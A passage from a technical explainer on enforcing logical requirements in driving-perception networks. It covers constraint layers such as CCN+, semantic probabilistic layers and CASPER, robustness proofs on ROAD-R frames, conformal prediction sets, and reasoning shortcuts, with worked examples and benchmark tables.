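When both scores are above 0.5, the order alone decides the colour. With Green first, even a light that scored 0.95 for Red and 0.55 for Green would come out green. Engineers could use this by putting Red before Green, so that every such light comes out red.

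### Compiling the requirements

Processing the labels one by one can leave a label with no score that meets every requirement. Suppose a box scores 0.8 for Push object, 0.7 for Cyclist and 0.4 for Pedestrian, and the layer processes the labels in that order. Anything that pushes an object is a pedestrian, so the Pedestrian score must be at least 0.8. But a cyclist can't be a pedestrian, so the Pedestrian score must also be at most 0.3.

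CCN+ avoids this by compiling the requirements before training, using a procedure that Buleshnyi and colleagues set out. The procedure first turns each clause into a rule about the clause's last label in the order. Here the rules are "if Push object, then Pedestrian" and "if Cyclist, then not Pedestrian". Then, working backwards from the last label, it uses resolution to combine each rule that requires a label with each rule that forbids it. The two rules about Pedestrian give a new one, "if Push object, then not Cyclist". The layer now lowers Cyclist to 0.2 before it reaches Pedestrian, which can then rise to 0.8 without violating any requirement.

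| Order | Push object | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Description at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | A cyclist pushing something |
| Push object, Cyclist, Pedestrian | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | A pedestrian pushing something |
| Pedestrian, Cyclist, Push object | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A cyclist |

Both results are admissible, but they describe different road users, who are likely to move at different speeds.

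### A PiShield requirement file

Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024), in *PiShield*, released a software package that adds such layers to networks built with PyTorch, a common programming library. The user supplies the number of labels and a text file with one requirement per line. If Pedestrian, Cyclist and Push object were the only labels, numbered 0, 1 and 2, the file could be:

```
y_0 or y_1
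not y_0 or not y_1
not y_2 or y_0
```

The first line requires an agent, the second bans having both, and the third allows only pedestrians to push. Users can train a network with the layer in place or, if they can't retrain a detector, apply the layer only to its scores.

The layer's corrections depend on how the requirements are worded. The PiShield paper gives an example with four labels, one for a traffic light and three for its colours. Its clauses require a traffic light to have a colour and forbid it to have two, but they don't limit the colours of anything else. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for the traffic light, 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green, and the traffic light comes last in the order. The layer leaves both colour scores unchanged and lowers the traffic light's score to 0.4. The labels now satisfy the requirements, but the car no longer detects the traffic light. ROAD-R avoids this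 problem because it bans Red with Green for every box.

### Training through the layer

When the layer sets Green to 1 − Red, Green's original score no longer affects the output. If the annotation says the light is green, training can raise the output for Green only by lowering Red, which is what we want.

With other requirements, the same mechanism can teach the network something false. Suppose a pedestrian is not pushing anything, and the network scores Push object at 0.3 and Pedestrian at 0.2. If Push object comes first, the layer raises Pedestrian to 0.3. One part of the ordinary loss then tends to lower the Push object score, because the pedestrian is not pushing anything, and another tends to raise it, because that would raise the output for Pedestrian. If p is the score for Push object, the two parts sum to −ln(1 − p) − ln p, which is lowest at p = 0.5. Training would therefore move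 the Push object score the wrong way, from 0.3 towards 0.5, and would not correct Pedestrian's own score.

For this reason, Giunchiglia argues that the layer and the loss have to change together, so that the network learns when to rely on a rule. CCN+ uses its own version of the usual loss.

### The results on ROAD-R

The PyPI page for *PiShield* lists f-mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for the six kinds of detector from the 2022 test, each trained with and without the layer.

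| Detector | Without layer | With layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 26.34 | 27.93 | 1.59 |
| I3D | 29.30 | 30.98 | 1.68 |
| RCGRU | 29.24 | 30.50 | 1.26 |
| RCLSTM | 28.93 | 30.42 | 1.49 |
| RCN | 29.26 | 30.02 | 0.76 |
| SlowFast | 29.73 | 31.88 | 2.15 |
| Average | 28.80 | 30.29 | 1.49 |

All six detectors improved, which would be unlikely if the layer made no difference. The average gain is twice the 0.7 points from the Łukasiewicz penalty in 2022. But the detectors averaged 28.80 without the layer, against 29.57 without the penalty in 2022, so the final averages are almost identical, at 30.29 with the layer and 30.25 with the penalty. For RCGRU, the layer's 30.50 is below the 31.81 that Giunchiglia and colleagues reached with the penalty and repair together. So the layer may be no more accurate than the older methods, although unlike the penalty it guarantees admissible labels.

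The page doesn't give the label order behind these figures. In their own test of CCN+, Buleshnyi and colleagues put the labels that appear in the most clauses first. On ROAD-R, that order would partly depend on the 129 redundant clauses. Deleting them could change the order and the detector's output, even though it wouldn't change which predictions are admissible.

That test, on synthetic data, was less favourable to CCN+. With twice as many clauses as outputs, CCN+ raised accuracy by 1.0%, compared with 3.9% for MaxSAT repair. With four times as many clauses as outputs, MaxSAT repair raised accuracy by 1.6% but CCN+ lowered it by 1.6%, a drop only slightly larger than its standard error.

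One likely reason is that CCN+ doesn't minimise its changes to the prediction. Suppose a person scores 0.9 for Pedestrian, 0.8 for Move away and 0.9 for Right pavement, but also 0.55 for AV traffic light. The nearest admissible prediction drops AV traffic light. But if that label comes first in the order, CCN+ keeps it and lowers both Pedestrian and Move away to 0.45, so the person is labelled as a traffic light on the right pavement.

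Empty boxes also cause difficulty, because ROAD-R requires every box to have an agent. Suppose all 41 scores for a patch of road are 0.02. Under the Gödel calculation, every score the layer can produce is either 0.02 or 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so at least one agent must score 0.98. MaxSAT repair also adds a label to such a box, but with a score only just above the threshold. A detector with this layer would need to discard empty boxes first, for example by their agentness, or it could report, with near certainty, road users that don't exist.

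### Semantic probabilistic layers

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, correct the probabilities of whole combinations of labels instead of individual scores. Their layer calculates

p(y) = q(y) × c(y) / Z,

where q(y) is the probability the network gives to a combination y, and c(y) is 1 if y satisfies the requirements and 0 otherwise. Z is the total probability of all admissible combinations, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. If q treats the labels as independent, Z is the weighted model count. For our traffic light, with only the ban on having both colours, Z is 0.28 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.58.

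| Colours | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.58 = 0.48 |
| Green only | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.58 = 0.31 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.58 = 0.21 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0 |

The most probable combination is Red alone, whatever the order of the labels.

Like semantic loss, the layer calculates Z with an arithmetic circuit compiled from the requirements. For the traffic light, the circuit could be

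Red × (not Green) + (not Red) × (Green + not Green).

Putting in the scores gives Z = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.58. Replacing each addition with "take the larger" gives the probability of the best combination, which is Red alone, as max(0.28, 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28. The shortcut works because each multiplication joins parts about different labels, and each addition joins alternatives that can't both be true. The network's own distribution must also be a circuit with a compatible structure. The time to calculate Z is then at most proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes.

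The layer partly answers van Krieken and colleagues' objection that semantic loss treats labels as independent. If glare hides which lamp is lit, the network can give both Red and Green a score of 0.99. Ruling out both being lit leaves a 49.7% chance of red, a 49.7% chance of green and a 0.5% chance of neither, which is close to the sensible belief that red and green are equally likely. If a requirement needs more than this, Ahmed and colleagues can mix several independent distributions.

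The layer was tested on maps from the computer game Warcraft II, where a network has to mark the path with the lowest total weight across a 12 × 12 grid. In this test, an output is valid if the marked squares form a path.

| Method | Valid paths | Exactly right | Individual labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 56.9% | 55.0% | 97.7% |
| With semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% | 97.7% |
| With the layer | 100% | 78.2% | 96.3% |

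The layer predicted far more whole paths correctly but slightly fewer individual squares, because a wrong but valid path can differ from the right one in many places. On ROAD-R, f-mAP could similarly fail to reflect an improvement in complete descriptions, because it scores each label separately.

The main drawback is the size of the circuit, which reached about 10 billion for the Warcraft maps. ROAD-R's requirements are much simpler, and Bortolotti and colleagues have trained networks whose output layers give zero probability to the combinations ROAD-R forbids.

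### CASPER

Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, designed a layer for problems too large for either of these methods. It works with variables that each take exactly one of several values, such as a Sudoku cell with nine possible digits. The network gives each value a probability.

Like CCN+, CASPER processes the variables in an order that the user chooses, and it compiles the requirements beforehand so that an early choice can't leave a later variable without any allowed value. For each variable, it picks the most probable value that the earlier choices allow. Suppose the layer has already chosen Push object, and the probabilities for the agent are 0.6 for Cyclist, 0.3 for Pedestrian and 0.1 for Car. Only Pedestrian is allowed, so CASPER replaces the probabilities of Cyclist and Pedestrian with their average, 0.45, then puts Pedestrian ahead by a tiny margin and leaves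 Car at 0.1.

The exact method is a projection, which moves the probabilities to the nearest set in which an allowed value has or shares the highest probability. CASPER uses a faster approximation that replaces the probabilities of the chosen value and every value ranked above it with their average. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the last value is allowed, the exact projection gives 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, while CASPER gives about 0.33 for all three. Konathala and colleagues prove that the approximation always selects the same value as the exact method.

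They also used the Warcraft maps, with a limit of five seconds per training example. The table gives the percentage of paths that are valid, then the percentage that have the lowest total weight.

| Method | 12 × 12 grid | 30 × 30 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5 / 59.7 | 6.4 / 5.1 |
| CCN+ | 100 / 74.2 | Timed out |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | Timed out | Timed out |
| CASPER, added after training | 100 / 78.3 | 100 / 11.5 |
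| CASPER, in training and prediction | 100 / 78.7 | 100 / 12.1 |

The semantic probabilistic layer had worked on the smaller grid in its designers' test, but Konathala and colleagues described the path differently, step by step, and set a strict time limit. On the larger grid, CASPER's paths were always valid, but nearly nine in ten were not optimal.

The last two rows suggest that training through the layer added little. When Konathala and colleagues trained a network with CASPER and then removed the layer, only 60.5% of the network's paths on the smaller grid were valid, slightly fewer than for the ordinary network. The network evidently had not learned to meet the requirements without the layer.

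In a second task, the network read a row of handwritten digits and added them up. CCN+ and the semantic probabilistic layer handled two digits but timed out at 16, whereas CASPER reached 1,024. Its training time per pass through the data grew from 1.5 to 240 seconds. The layer ensures that the total matches the digits the network read, but it can't ensure that the network read them correctly. At 99.5% accuracy per digit, the chance of reading all 1,024 correctly is about 0.6%.

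CASPER completed 66.0% of Sudoku boards correctly, compared with 25.2% for the best competing method. The gap narrowed after a second network blanked out doubtful cells and a conventional solver refilled them, with CASPER at 84.7% and the best competing method at 81.0%.

None of the three tasks uses driving data. One could apply CASPER to ROAD-R by treating the agent as a single variable with ten values. This would remove the need for the 45 bans on pairs of agents and the requirement to have an agent. The 31 actions and locations would have to be separate yes-or-no variables, because several can apply at once. The other two approaches can already handle ROAD-R's 243 short clauses, so CASPER's scalability matters less here than it would for requirements that link many road users or many frames.

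### What each layer guarantees

| | CCN+ | Semantic probabilistic layer | CASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What satisfies the requirements | The labels that score above 0.5 | Every combination with a probability above zero | The top values of all the variables, taken together |
| Can the order change the labels? | Yes | No, if the network's distribution stays the same | Yes |
| What makes it expensive | Many new rules from compiling | A large circuit | Requirements that link many variables, especially in a bad order |

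As with MaxSAT repair, CCN+'s guarantee covers only one threshold. If the layer sets Red to 0.7 and Green to 0.3, the light has one colour at a threshold of 0.5 but two at 0.25. A required label that the layer has raised to 0.7 disappears at a threshold of 0.8. To use a different threshold safely, one would have to rescale the scores before the layer so that the chosen threshold falls at 0.5.

A semantic probabilistic layer needs no threshold if the software takes a whole combination of labels from it. If the software instead computes each label's total probability across combinations and applies a threshold, the result can violate the requirements. Suppose the layer gives a box a 40% chance of being a pedestrian, 35% a cyclist and 25% a motorbike. Each option is admissible, but none passes a threshold of 0.5, so the box gets no agent label and violates the requirement that it have one.

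Averaging the scores over a tube can have the same effect. A box might score 0.9 for Pedestrian in one frame, 0.9 for Cyclist in the next and 0.9 for Motorbike in the third, with the other two agents at 0.1 each time. At a threshold of 0.5, every frame has exactly one agent, but the averages are all 0.37, so the tube has no agent. The software would have to apply the layer again after averaging.

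All three layers enforce the formula exactly as written, including mistakes such as the ban on pushing in the language model's version of ROAD-R.

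## Testing whether a requirement survives small image changes

An output layer that enforces a requirement enforces it for every image, so no change to the pixels can cause a violation. Without such a layer, a detector may only narrowly satisfy a requirement on a recorded frame. If a traffic light scores 0.70 for Red and 0.49 for Green at a threshold of 0.5, a slight change in brightness could raise Green to 0.51, giving the light both labels.

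Testing every small change to an image is impossible. A 240 × 320 colour image has 230,400 numbers, and if each could go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the count of possible images would have about 110,000 digits. Robustness verification instead calculates limits on the network's scores that hold for every image within a given distance of the original. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) extended this method from single networks to logical formulas and tried it on frames from the Oxford videos.

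### The brake-or-accelerate formula

In their example, two networks receive the same dashcam image. One scores "red light" and "car in front", and the other scores "brake" and "accelerate". The formula has two parts:

(Red light ∨ Car in front) → Brake

Accelerate ↔ ¬Brake

The double arrow means that the vehicle either brakes or accelerates, but not both. Suppose the scores are 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front, 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating. Braking satisfies the formula whatever is on the road, which contributes 0.7. Accelerating satisfies it only if there is no red light and no car in front, which contributes 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024. The probability that the formula holds, called its weighted model count, is 0.7 + 0.024 = 0.724.

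This calculation relies on the design of the second network, whose two scores always add up to 1. If all four scores were independent, the result would be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.497.

Manginas and colleagues call a frame robust if the probability that the formula holds stays above 0.5 for every permitted change to the image. This threshold is lenient. If the scores are 0.7 for a red light, 0 for a car in front and 0.7 for accelerating, the probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, which passes. But if each score above 0.5 counts as a yes, the networks' outputs are a red light and accelerating, which the formula forbids.

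### From pixel bounds to a proof

The proof starts by giving each pixel value a range. If the value is 0.500 and the largest permitted change is 0.001, the range is 0.499 to 0.501. The verification program then goes through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, given the ranges in the layer before. This method, called interval bound propagation, produces a range for every score. Because the compiled formula consists only of additions, subtractions and multiplications, the program can treat it as a few more layers and calculate a range for the final probability in the same way.

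Say the ranges are 0.5 to 0.7 for a red light, 0.7 to 0.9 for a car in front, 0.6 to 0.8 for braking and 0.2 to 0.4 for accelerating. The lowest possible probability is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606, and the highest is 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.86. Since 0.606 is above 0.5, the frame is robust.

These bounds always hold but can be too wide. The 0.606 minimum combines the lowest score for braking with the lowest score for accelerating, although the two scores must add up to 1. The true minimum is 0.612, so the error is harmless here, but it can be much larger on an empty road. If a red light and a car in front each score between 0 and 0.1, braking between 0.1 and 0.6, and accelerating between 0.4 and 0.9, the calculated minimum is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.424, and the proof fails. The true minimum is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.83, so a frame may be robust even when the proof fails.

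Manginas and colleagues also describe an exact method for carrying the score ranges through the formula. The formula's lowest and highest probabilities always occur when each score is at one end of its range, so in the worst case a solver has to check every combination of ends. Four scores have 16 combinations, but 41 would have about 2.2 trillion. In the published version of their paper, they prove that a yes-or-no version of this problem is complete for NP^PP, a class believed to be harder than NP. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes exact probabilistic certification as particularly demanding, but cautions against concluding that symbolic methods cannot scale. The exact method wouldn't help on the empty road above, because it too gives braking and accelerating separate ranges.

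### The test on Oxford frames

Unlike the ROAD-R requirements, the formula links the contents of a whole frame to what the camera car is doing. Manginas and colleagues sampled the ROAD-R videos every two seconds and kept 3,143 frames that obey the formula. In each of these frames, the camera car is either moving forward with no red light in view and no car stopped in front, or stopped with at least one of these present. If they sampled all 170 minutes, they started with about 5,100 frames and left out nearly two in five. The omitted frames would include awkward cases, such as the camera car moving forward while a red light for another lane is in view.

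Both networks had six layers and were trained on 80% of the frames. On the remaining 20%, the detector was 97.2% accurate and the action network 96.3%. The table gives the share of test frames with a proof. The counts were calculated from the published percentages, which fit a test set of 628 frames.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Share proved robust | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% | 608 |
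| 0.00005 | 92.68% | 582 |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% | 519 |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% | 39 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0 |

Each frame took about 0.09 seconds, whatever the size of the change. The 20 frames without a proof in the first row may be frames where the networks already broke the formula, since each network made mistakes on about 3 to 4% of the test frames.

The changes are extremely small. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The largest change in the table is a quarter of a step, and the largest for which most frames have a proof is about a fortieth of a step. Brightening a single input pixel by one step would take the image outside the range of every proof. The experiment shows that the method runs on real road images, but it gives very little evidence of how the networks would cope with real camera noise.

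### How much the looser bounds cost

To measure what the faster method loses, Manginas and colleagues used a different task, adding handwritten digits. A network recognises each digit, and a formula gives the probability of each sum. They compared a method that uses interval bounds for both the network and the formula with a hybrid that uses interval bounds for the network and exact bounds for the formula. The shares of sums proved robust to pixel changes of up to 0.001 were as follows.

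| Digits in the sum | Interval bounds throughout | Exact bounds for the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The looser bounds were at most 1.6 percentage points worse here than the exact ones, which quickly took too long to compute. With changes of up to 0.01, the hybrid did not finish any five-digit sum in 72 hours.

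Fully exact verification is slower still. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, set out to verify properties such as "an autonomous vehicle has to stop in front of a stop sign" by translating the networks and the property into one logical problem for an exact solver called Marabou. When Manginas and colleagues ran Marabou on the digit network alone, without any formula, it took 314 seconds per image.

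The digit comparison doesn't measure the looseness that arises inside the network, because both methods use interval bounds there. Most of the looseness in the driving test arises inside the networks, since they are large and the formula is short. The fall from 83% to 6% could therefore reflect fragile networks, loose bounds or both. Searching for actual pixel changes that break the formula would help distinguish these explanations, but Manginas and colleagues don't report such a search.

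Ruling out changes that could not happen can tighten the bounds. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, argue that independent noise on every pixel of every frame is a poor model of an attack on video. An attacker is more likely to put a sticker on a bumper or a false sign by the road, which stays in view for many frames. For example, a unit might detect motion by subtracting a pixel's value in one frame from its value in the next. If both values change by the same amount, the difference stays the same. Interval bounds treat the two changes as independent and widen the range of the difference by twice the permitted change in each direction.

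Varghese and colleagues calculate exact bounds on how such shared changes affect the network's first layer, and use faster approximations for the other layers. On benchmarks that included driving videos, the share of correct predictions with a proof was up to 1.7 times as high as with interval bounds. They tested whether a network's answer stays the same, but not whether several answers satisfy a formula.

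### What a proof leaves open

A proof of robustness cannot show that the networks' outputs are correct, because a mistake can satisfy the formula and persist under small image changes. Suppose the light is red but the detector gives it a score of only 0.05. A car in front also scores 0.05, and accelerating scores 0.95. The probability that the formula holds is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.91, so the frame passes even though the car drives through a red light. If the detector had given the light a score of 0.95, the probability would have been about 0.10, and the frame would have failed. An action network that always brakes passes on every frame, because braking satisfies the formula whatever the detector's output.

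Small pixel changes also differ from the conditions that cause trouble on the road. Fog changes most pixels by many brightness steps, and a tree can hide a sign completely. One case in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combined heavy rain, fog, full cloud cover and a low sun with a tree in the way of a stop sign. Detection of the sign stayed outside the study's range for robust performance even as the car drew closer.

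Some researchers are extending proofs to more realistic image changes. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers camera movements, but treats snow and lens flare as more complex, longer-term goals. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies a network that locates points on an aircraft when the brightness or contrast changes, or when people stand nearby. For people, the proof covers all blends of the original image with up to four altered ones. Blending two images in which a person stands in different places produces two half-transparent people rather than one person halfway between, so the proof doesn't cover every place where someone might stand.

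Verifying a full detector would go beyond the object detection task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). That task uses a cut-down version of YOLOv2 on images of 52 × 52 pixels, with 845 possible boxes, while the ROAD-R detectors have about 67,000 per frame. The property to prove is also weak, since it requires only that at least one box still detects the same object. A detector can satisfy it even if it also predicts boxes around things that aren't there.

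The limits are similar for segmentation networks, which label every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that even the leading competitions include only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. For larger models, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) provides only statistical guarantees, which hold with high probability rather than for every permitted change. Its tests include road scenes.

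### Prediction sets that respect the requirements

Conformal prediction gives another kind of statistical guarantee. It returns a set of plausible answers, and uses annotated examples to decide how large the set must be to include the correct answer at least as often as we require. Suppose we want the set to contain the correct agent at least 90% of the time, and have 99 annotated boxes for calibration. For each box, we calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct agent. We then take the 90th smallest of the 99 results. If this is 0.75, the set for a new box contains every agent with a probability of at least 0.25. A box with 0.55 for Pedestrian, 0.35 for Cyclist and 0.10 for Car gets the set {Pedestrian, Cyclist}.

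Prediction sets built separately for a network's concepts and its final answer can contradict each other. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) presents COCOCO, a method for networks that first recognise concepts, such as a red light, and then use a rule to derive a final answer from them. COCOCO builds one set for the concepts and one for the answer, then removes anything in either set that has no counterpart in the other.

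Suppose the rule is that a car brakes exactly when there is a red light or a car in front. The concept set contains two combinations, "red light, no car" and "no red light, no car", and the answer set contains only "brake". COCOCO removes the second combination because it would mean accelerating. In the same step, it would remove any answer that no combination in the concept set leads to. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that one such step makes the sets consistent.

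If the concept set and the answer set each miss the truth at most 10% of the time, both revised sets contain it at least 80% of the time, because revision can remove the truth only if one of the original sets missed it. This holds only if the rule is right. In a test where the attributes didn't determine the answer, because some kinds of object shared the same list of attributes, the guaranteed rate for the answer fell to 62%, although the measured rate was 89%.

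On chest X-rays, COCOCO reduced the average concept set from 5.3 combinations to 2.9, compared with an earlier method that revises only the answers, but the share of sets containing the truth fell from 91% to 83%. Other tests used handwritten digits, restaurant reviews, and photographs of objects and animals. None of the named test sets contains road scenes. Bortolotti and colleagues mention the driving dataset BDD-OIA only as an example where the large number of concepts makes their method slow.

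ROAD-R has no final answer to derive, but its requirements could still shrink a set of candidate label combinations. A person half hidden behind a van could be labelled Pedestrian or Cyclist, each with or without Push object, which gives four combinations. The requirements rule out Cyclist with Push object. Removing it does not reduce coverage if the requirements are true, because the correct combination always satisfies them.

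The number of labels is a bigger obstacle. COCOCO's standard version calibrates each concept separately, so a total miss rate of 10% split across 41 labels leaves about 0.24% for each. At that rate, many labels would stay undecided, and just ten undecided labels produce 1,024 combinations. A variant avoids this split, but it is also untested on road scenes.

The guarantee is also an average over scenes like those used for calibration. The sets could contain the correct answer for 95% of cars but only 50% of wheelchair users and still meet a 90% target overall. If the method were calibrated on Oxford's streets, the guarantee would not apply in an American city.

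## Why consistent labels can still be false

With repair, the best detector in the 2022 test satisfied every requirement on every box, yet its f-mAP was only 31.81%. Some of its errors will have been missing or badly placed boxes, but consistent labels can also be wrong because the requirements allow a false description as well as the true one, because training attached the wrong meaning to a label, or because a requirement is itself false.

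### A wrong description that breaks no rule

Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead in the camera car's lane, and the detector outputs Pedestrian, Move away and AV lane. Pedestrians can walk away from the car in its own lane, so these labels satisfy all 243 requirements. Planning software that uses them will predict a person moving at walking pace, when the cyclist may be riding at 15 miles an hour.

The requirements catch this mistake only if the detector also reports something a pedestrian can't do, such as turning or indicating. Of the 1,763 sets of actions the requirements allow for a cyclist, 80 are also allowed for a pedestrian. That is less than 5%, but it includes the sets that matter most on the road. In *ROAD-Waymo*, the labels for moving away, moving towards and stopping appear 13,866 times on 18,510 cyclist boxes, and all three are also allowed for pedestrians.

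Mutual exclusion limits how many agent labels a box can have. Ten agent labels can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and requiring exactly one label leaves ten. This rules out 99% of the combinations but doesn't indicate which of the remaining ten is correct. A detector that picked one of them at random would always satisfy these requirements and would be right about one time in ten.

The other clauses treat the six kinds of motor vehicle identically, so exchanging Car and Bus throughout the list leaves its meaning unchanged. The same is true of Red, Amber and Green, so the labels can still satisfy the requirements if every red light is labelled green and every green light red. The six vehicle names can be assigned in 720 ways and the three colours in six, which gives 4,320 versions of the labels that satisfy the requirements equally well.

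A detector that ignored the image and labelled every box Car and Stop, with any one location, would never violate a requirement. On ROAD-Waymo, it would also get the agent and action right for 42% of the boxes, because 1.75 million of the 4.14 million annotated boxes show stationary cars.

### How a network can confuse red lights with pedestrians

A detector normally learns which colour is red from annotations, but some networks learn their labels indirectly, from the decisions that those labels imply. BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving images, records what the car should do in each image and the reasons, which are 21 yes-or-no concepts such as whether there is a red light. Annotating the reasons takes much more work than annotating the decision. Training on the decisions alone and using the rules of the road to infer the reasons avoids that work.

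A simplified version has two concepts, Red light and Pedestrian. The rule is that the car stops if there is a red light or a pedestrian in the way, and otherwise goes. The network outputs the two concepts, the rule turns them into a decision, and training checks only the decision. Suppose the network swaps the concepts, labelling red lights as pedestrians and pedestrians as red lights.

| In the image | Network's concepts | Decision | Correct? |
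|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Yes |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Yes |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Yes |
| Both | Both | Stop | Yes |

Every decision is right, so the training loss is as low as it can be, and more images of the same kind won't correct the mistake. The error matters when the concepts are used with a different rule. An ambulance, for example, may be allowed to pass a red light with care but must still stop for people. An ambulance using this network with that rule would stop at a red light at an empty crossing and drive on towards a pedestrian.

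Such a solution is called a reasoning shortcut. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, define it as a network that fits the training decisions as well as possible but whose concepts don't match the true ones. Write g for the true concepts in an image, α(g) for the network's version of them, and β for the rule that turns concepts into a decision. The network's decisions are all correct if

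β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g in the training data. The intended solution is α(g) = g, and any other α that passes is a shortcut.

In the example, the network has to correctly read an image with no red light and no pedestrian, or it would stop for no reason. It can read each of the other three kinds of image as Red light, Pedestrian or both. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions, of which 26 are shortcuts. In one of them, the network reports a red light whenever it should stop and never reports a pedestrian.

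Restricting each score to the relevant part of the image can help. If the Red light score depended only on the traffic light and the Pedestrian score only on the person, the correct solution would be the only one left. But a network that processes the whole image can use the person as evidence for a red light.

### Measuring shortcuts with rsbench

Testing a network's decisions can't reveal a shortcut, so its concepts must be compared with annotations it didn't train on. rsbench, a collection of tasks released in 2024, provides a way to do this, and Bortolotti and colleagues later extended it into auto-nesy-bench. Andolfi and Giunchiglia used three of its tasks. In one, a network sees two handwritten digits and is taught only their sum, using a limited selection of pairs. If the selection were just 0 + 6 and 2 + 8, the network could read them as 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 and get every sum right. Another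 task involves patterns of coloured shapes, and the third is BDD-OIA.

The table gives results for DeepProbLog, which calculates the probability of each answer from a network's concept scores and a set of rules. The first number is the concept F1. The second measures collapse, which is higher when the network merges different concepts into one.

| Task | Rules alone | Pretraining on labelled examples | Prototypes |
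|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | 0.04 / 0.67 | 0.55 / 0.32 | 0.96 / 0.00 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.25 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.00 |
| BDD-OIA | 0.08 / 0.82 | 0.05 / 0.85 | 0.16 / 0.35 |

With the rules alone, the concepts were mostly wrong in all three tasks. CCN+, an output layer that guarantees consistency, did no better, and its concept F1 on the digit sums was 0.01.

### Prototypes: a few labelled examples as anchors

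The last column shows the remedy that Andolfi and Giunchiglia propose. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space. A concept's prototype is the average of the points for its labelled examples, and the network scores a new image by its distance from each prototype. If the squared distance is 1 from the "red light" prototype and 3 from the "no red light" prototype, the probability of a red light is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 0.88.

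Training on unlabelled images now takes account of the image's appearance as well as the rule. In one worked example, the image shows a dog, and the possible labels are Dog, Cat, Duck and Shark. The size of the rule's correction is about 2.0 for Dog, 0.3 for Cat, 0.25 for Duck and 0.0005 for Shark. In an ordinary network, it would be about 1.0 for all four.

The method needs few labels. One image per concept was enough for the digits and shapes, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images for BDD-OIA. By contrast, labelling every 4 and 9 in the digit task, without prototypes, left DeepProbLog's F1 at 0.01. F1 reached 0.96 only when the researchers also added to the loss a term based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its predictions.

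However, F1 on the coloured shapes fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled examples, and to 0.42 when two had none. The theory also assumes that images with the same concept lie closest to the same prototype. This is easier to achieve for a printed triangle than for a pedestrian, who may be near or far, in sunshine or behind a van.

Results are much weaker on BDD-OIA, the task closest to real driving. Collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, a large drop compared with the reported spread of about 0.1. F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but this gain is smaller than its spread of about 0.15. So the network merged fewer concepts, but there is little evidence that it labelled them more accurately, and most of its reasons were still wrong.

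### Checking whether the rules allow another reading

One can also check the rules for shortcuts before training, instead of changing the network. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use a solver to list every way of matching network outputs to labels that satisfies the rules. If the intended matching is the only one, the rules allow no shortcuts. Any other matching is a shortcut that a network might learn.

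A quick test is to swap two labels. If the rules still hold, they fail the test. They fail for Red light and Pedestrian, because swapping these labels changes no decision, and they also fail for Red and Green in ROAD-R. Rules must pass this test to have a unique solution, but passing doesn't guarantee one. Takemura and colleagues show this with a number puzzle that has an equivalent in traffic lights. Suppose the only rule is that an American light goes from green to amber, from amber to red, and from red back to green. Swapping any two colours reverses the order, so the rule passes. But a network could still label green as "amber", amber as "red" and red as "green", because this preserves the order.

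When the solver finds a shortcut, the repair program adds a fact that excludes it, such as "this output means Red light". It repeats this until only the intended solution remains, which takes at most as many facts as there were shortcuts, and often far fewer. In one example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require only that the first and last digits add up to 3, as do the middle two. There are eight solutions, but labelling the first two outputs leaves one.

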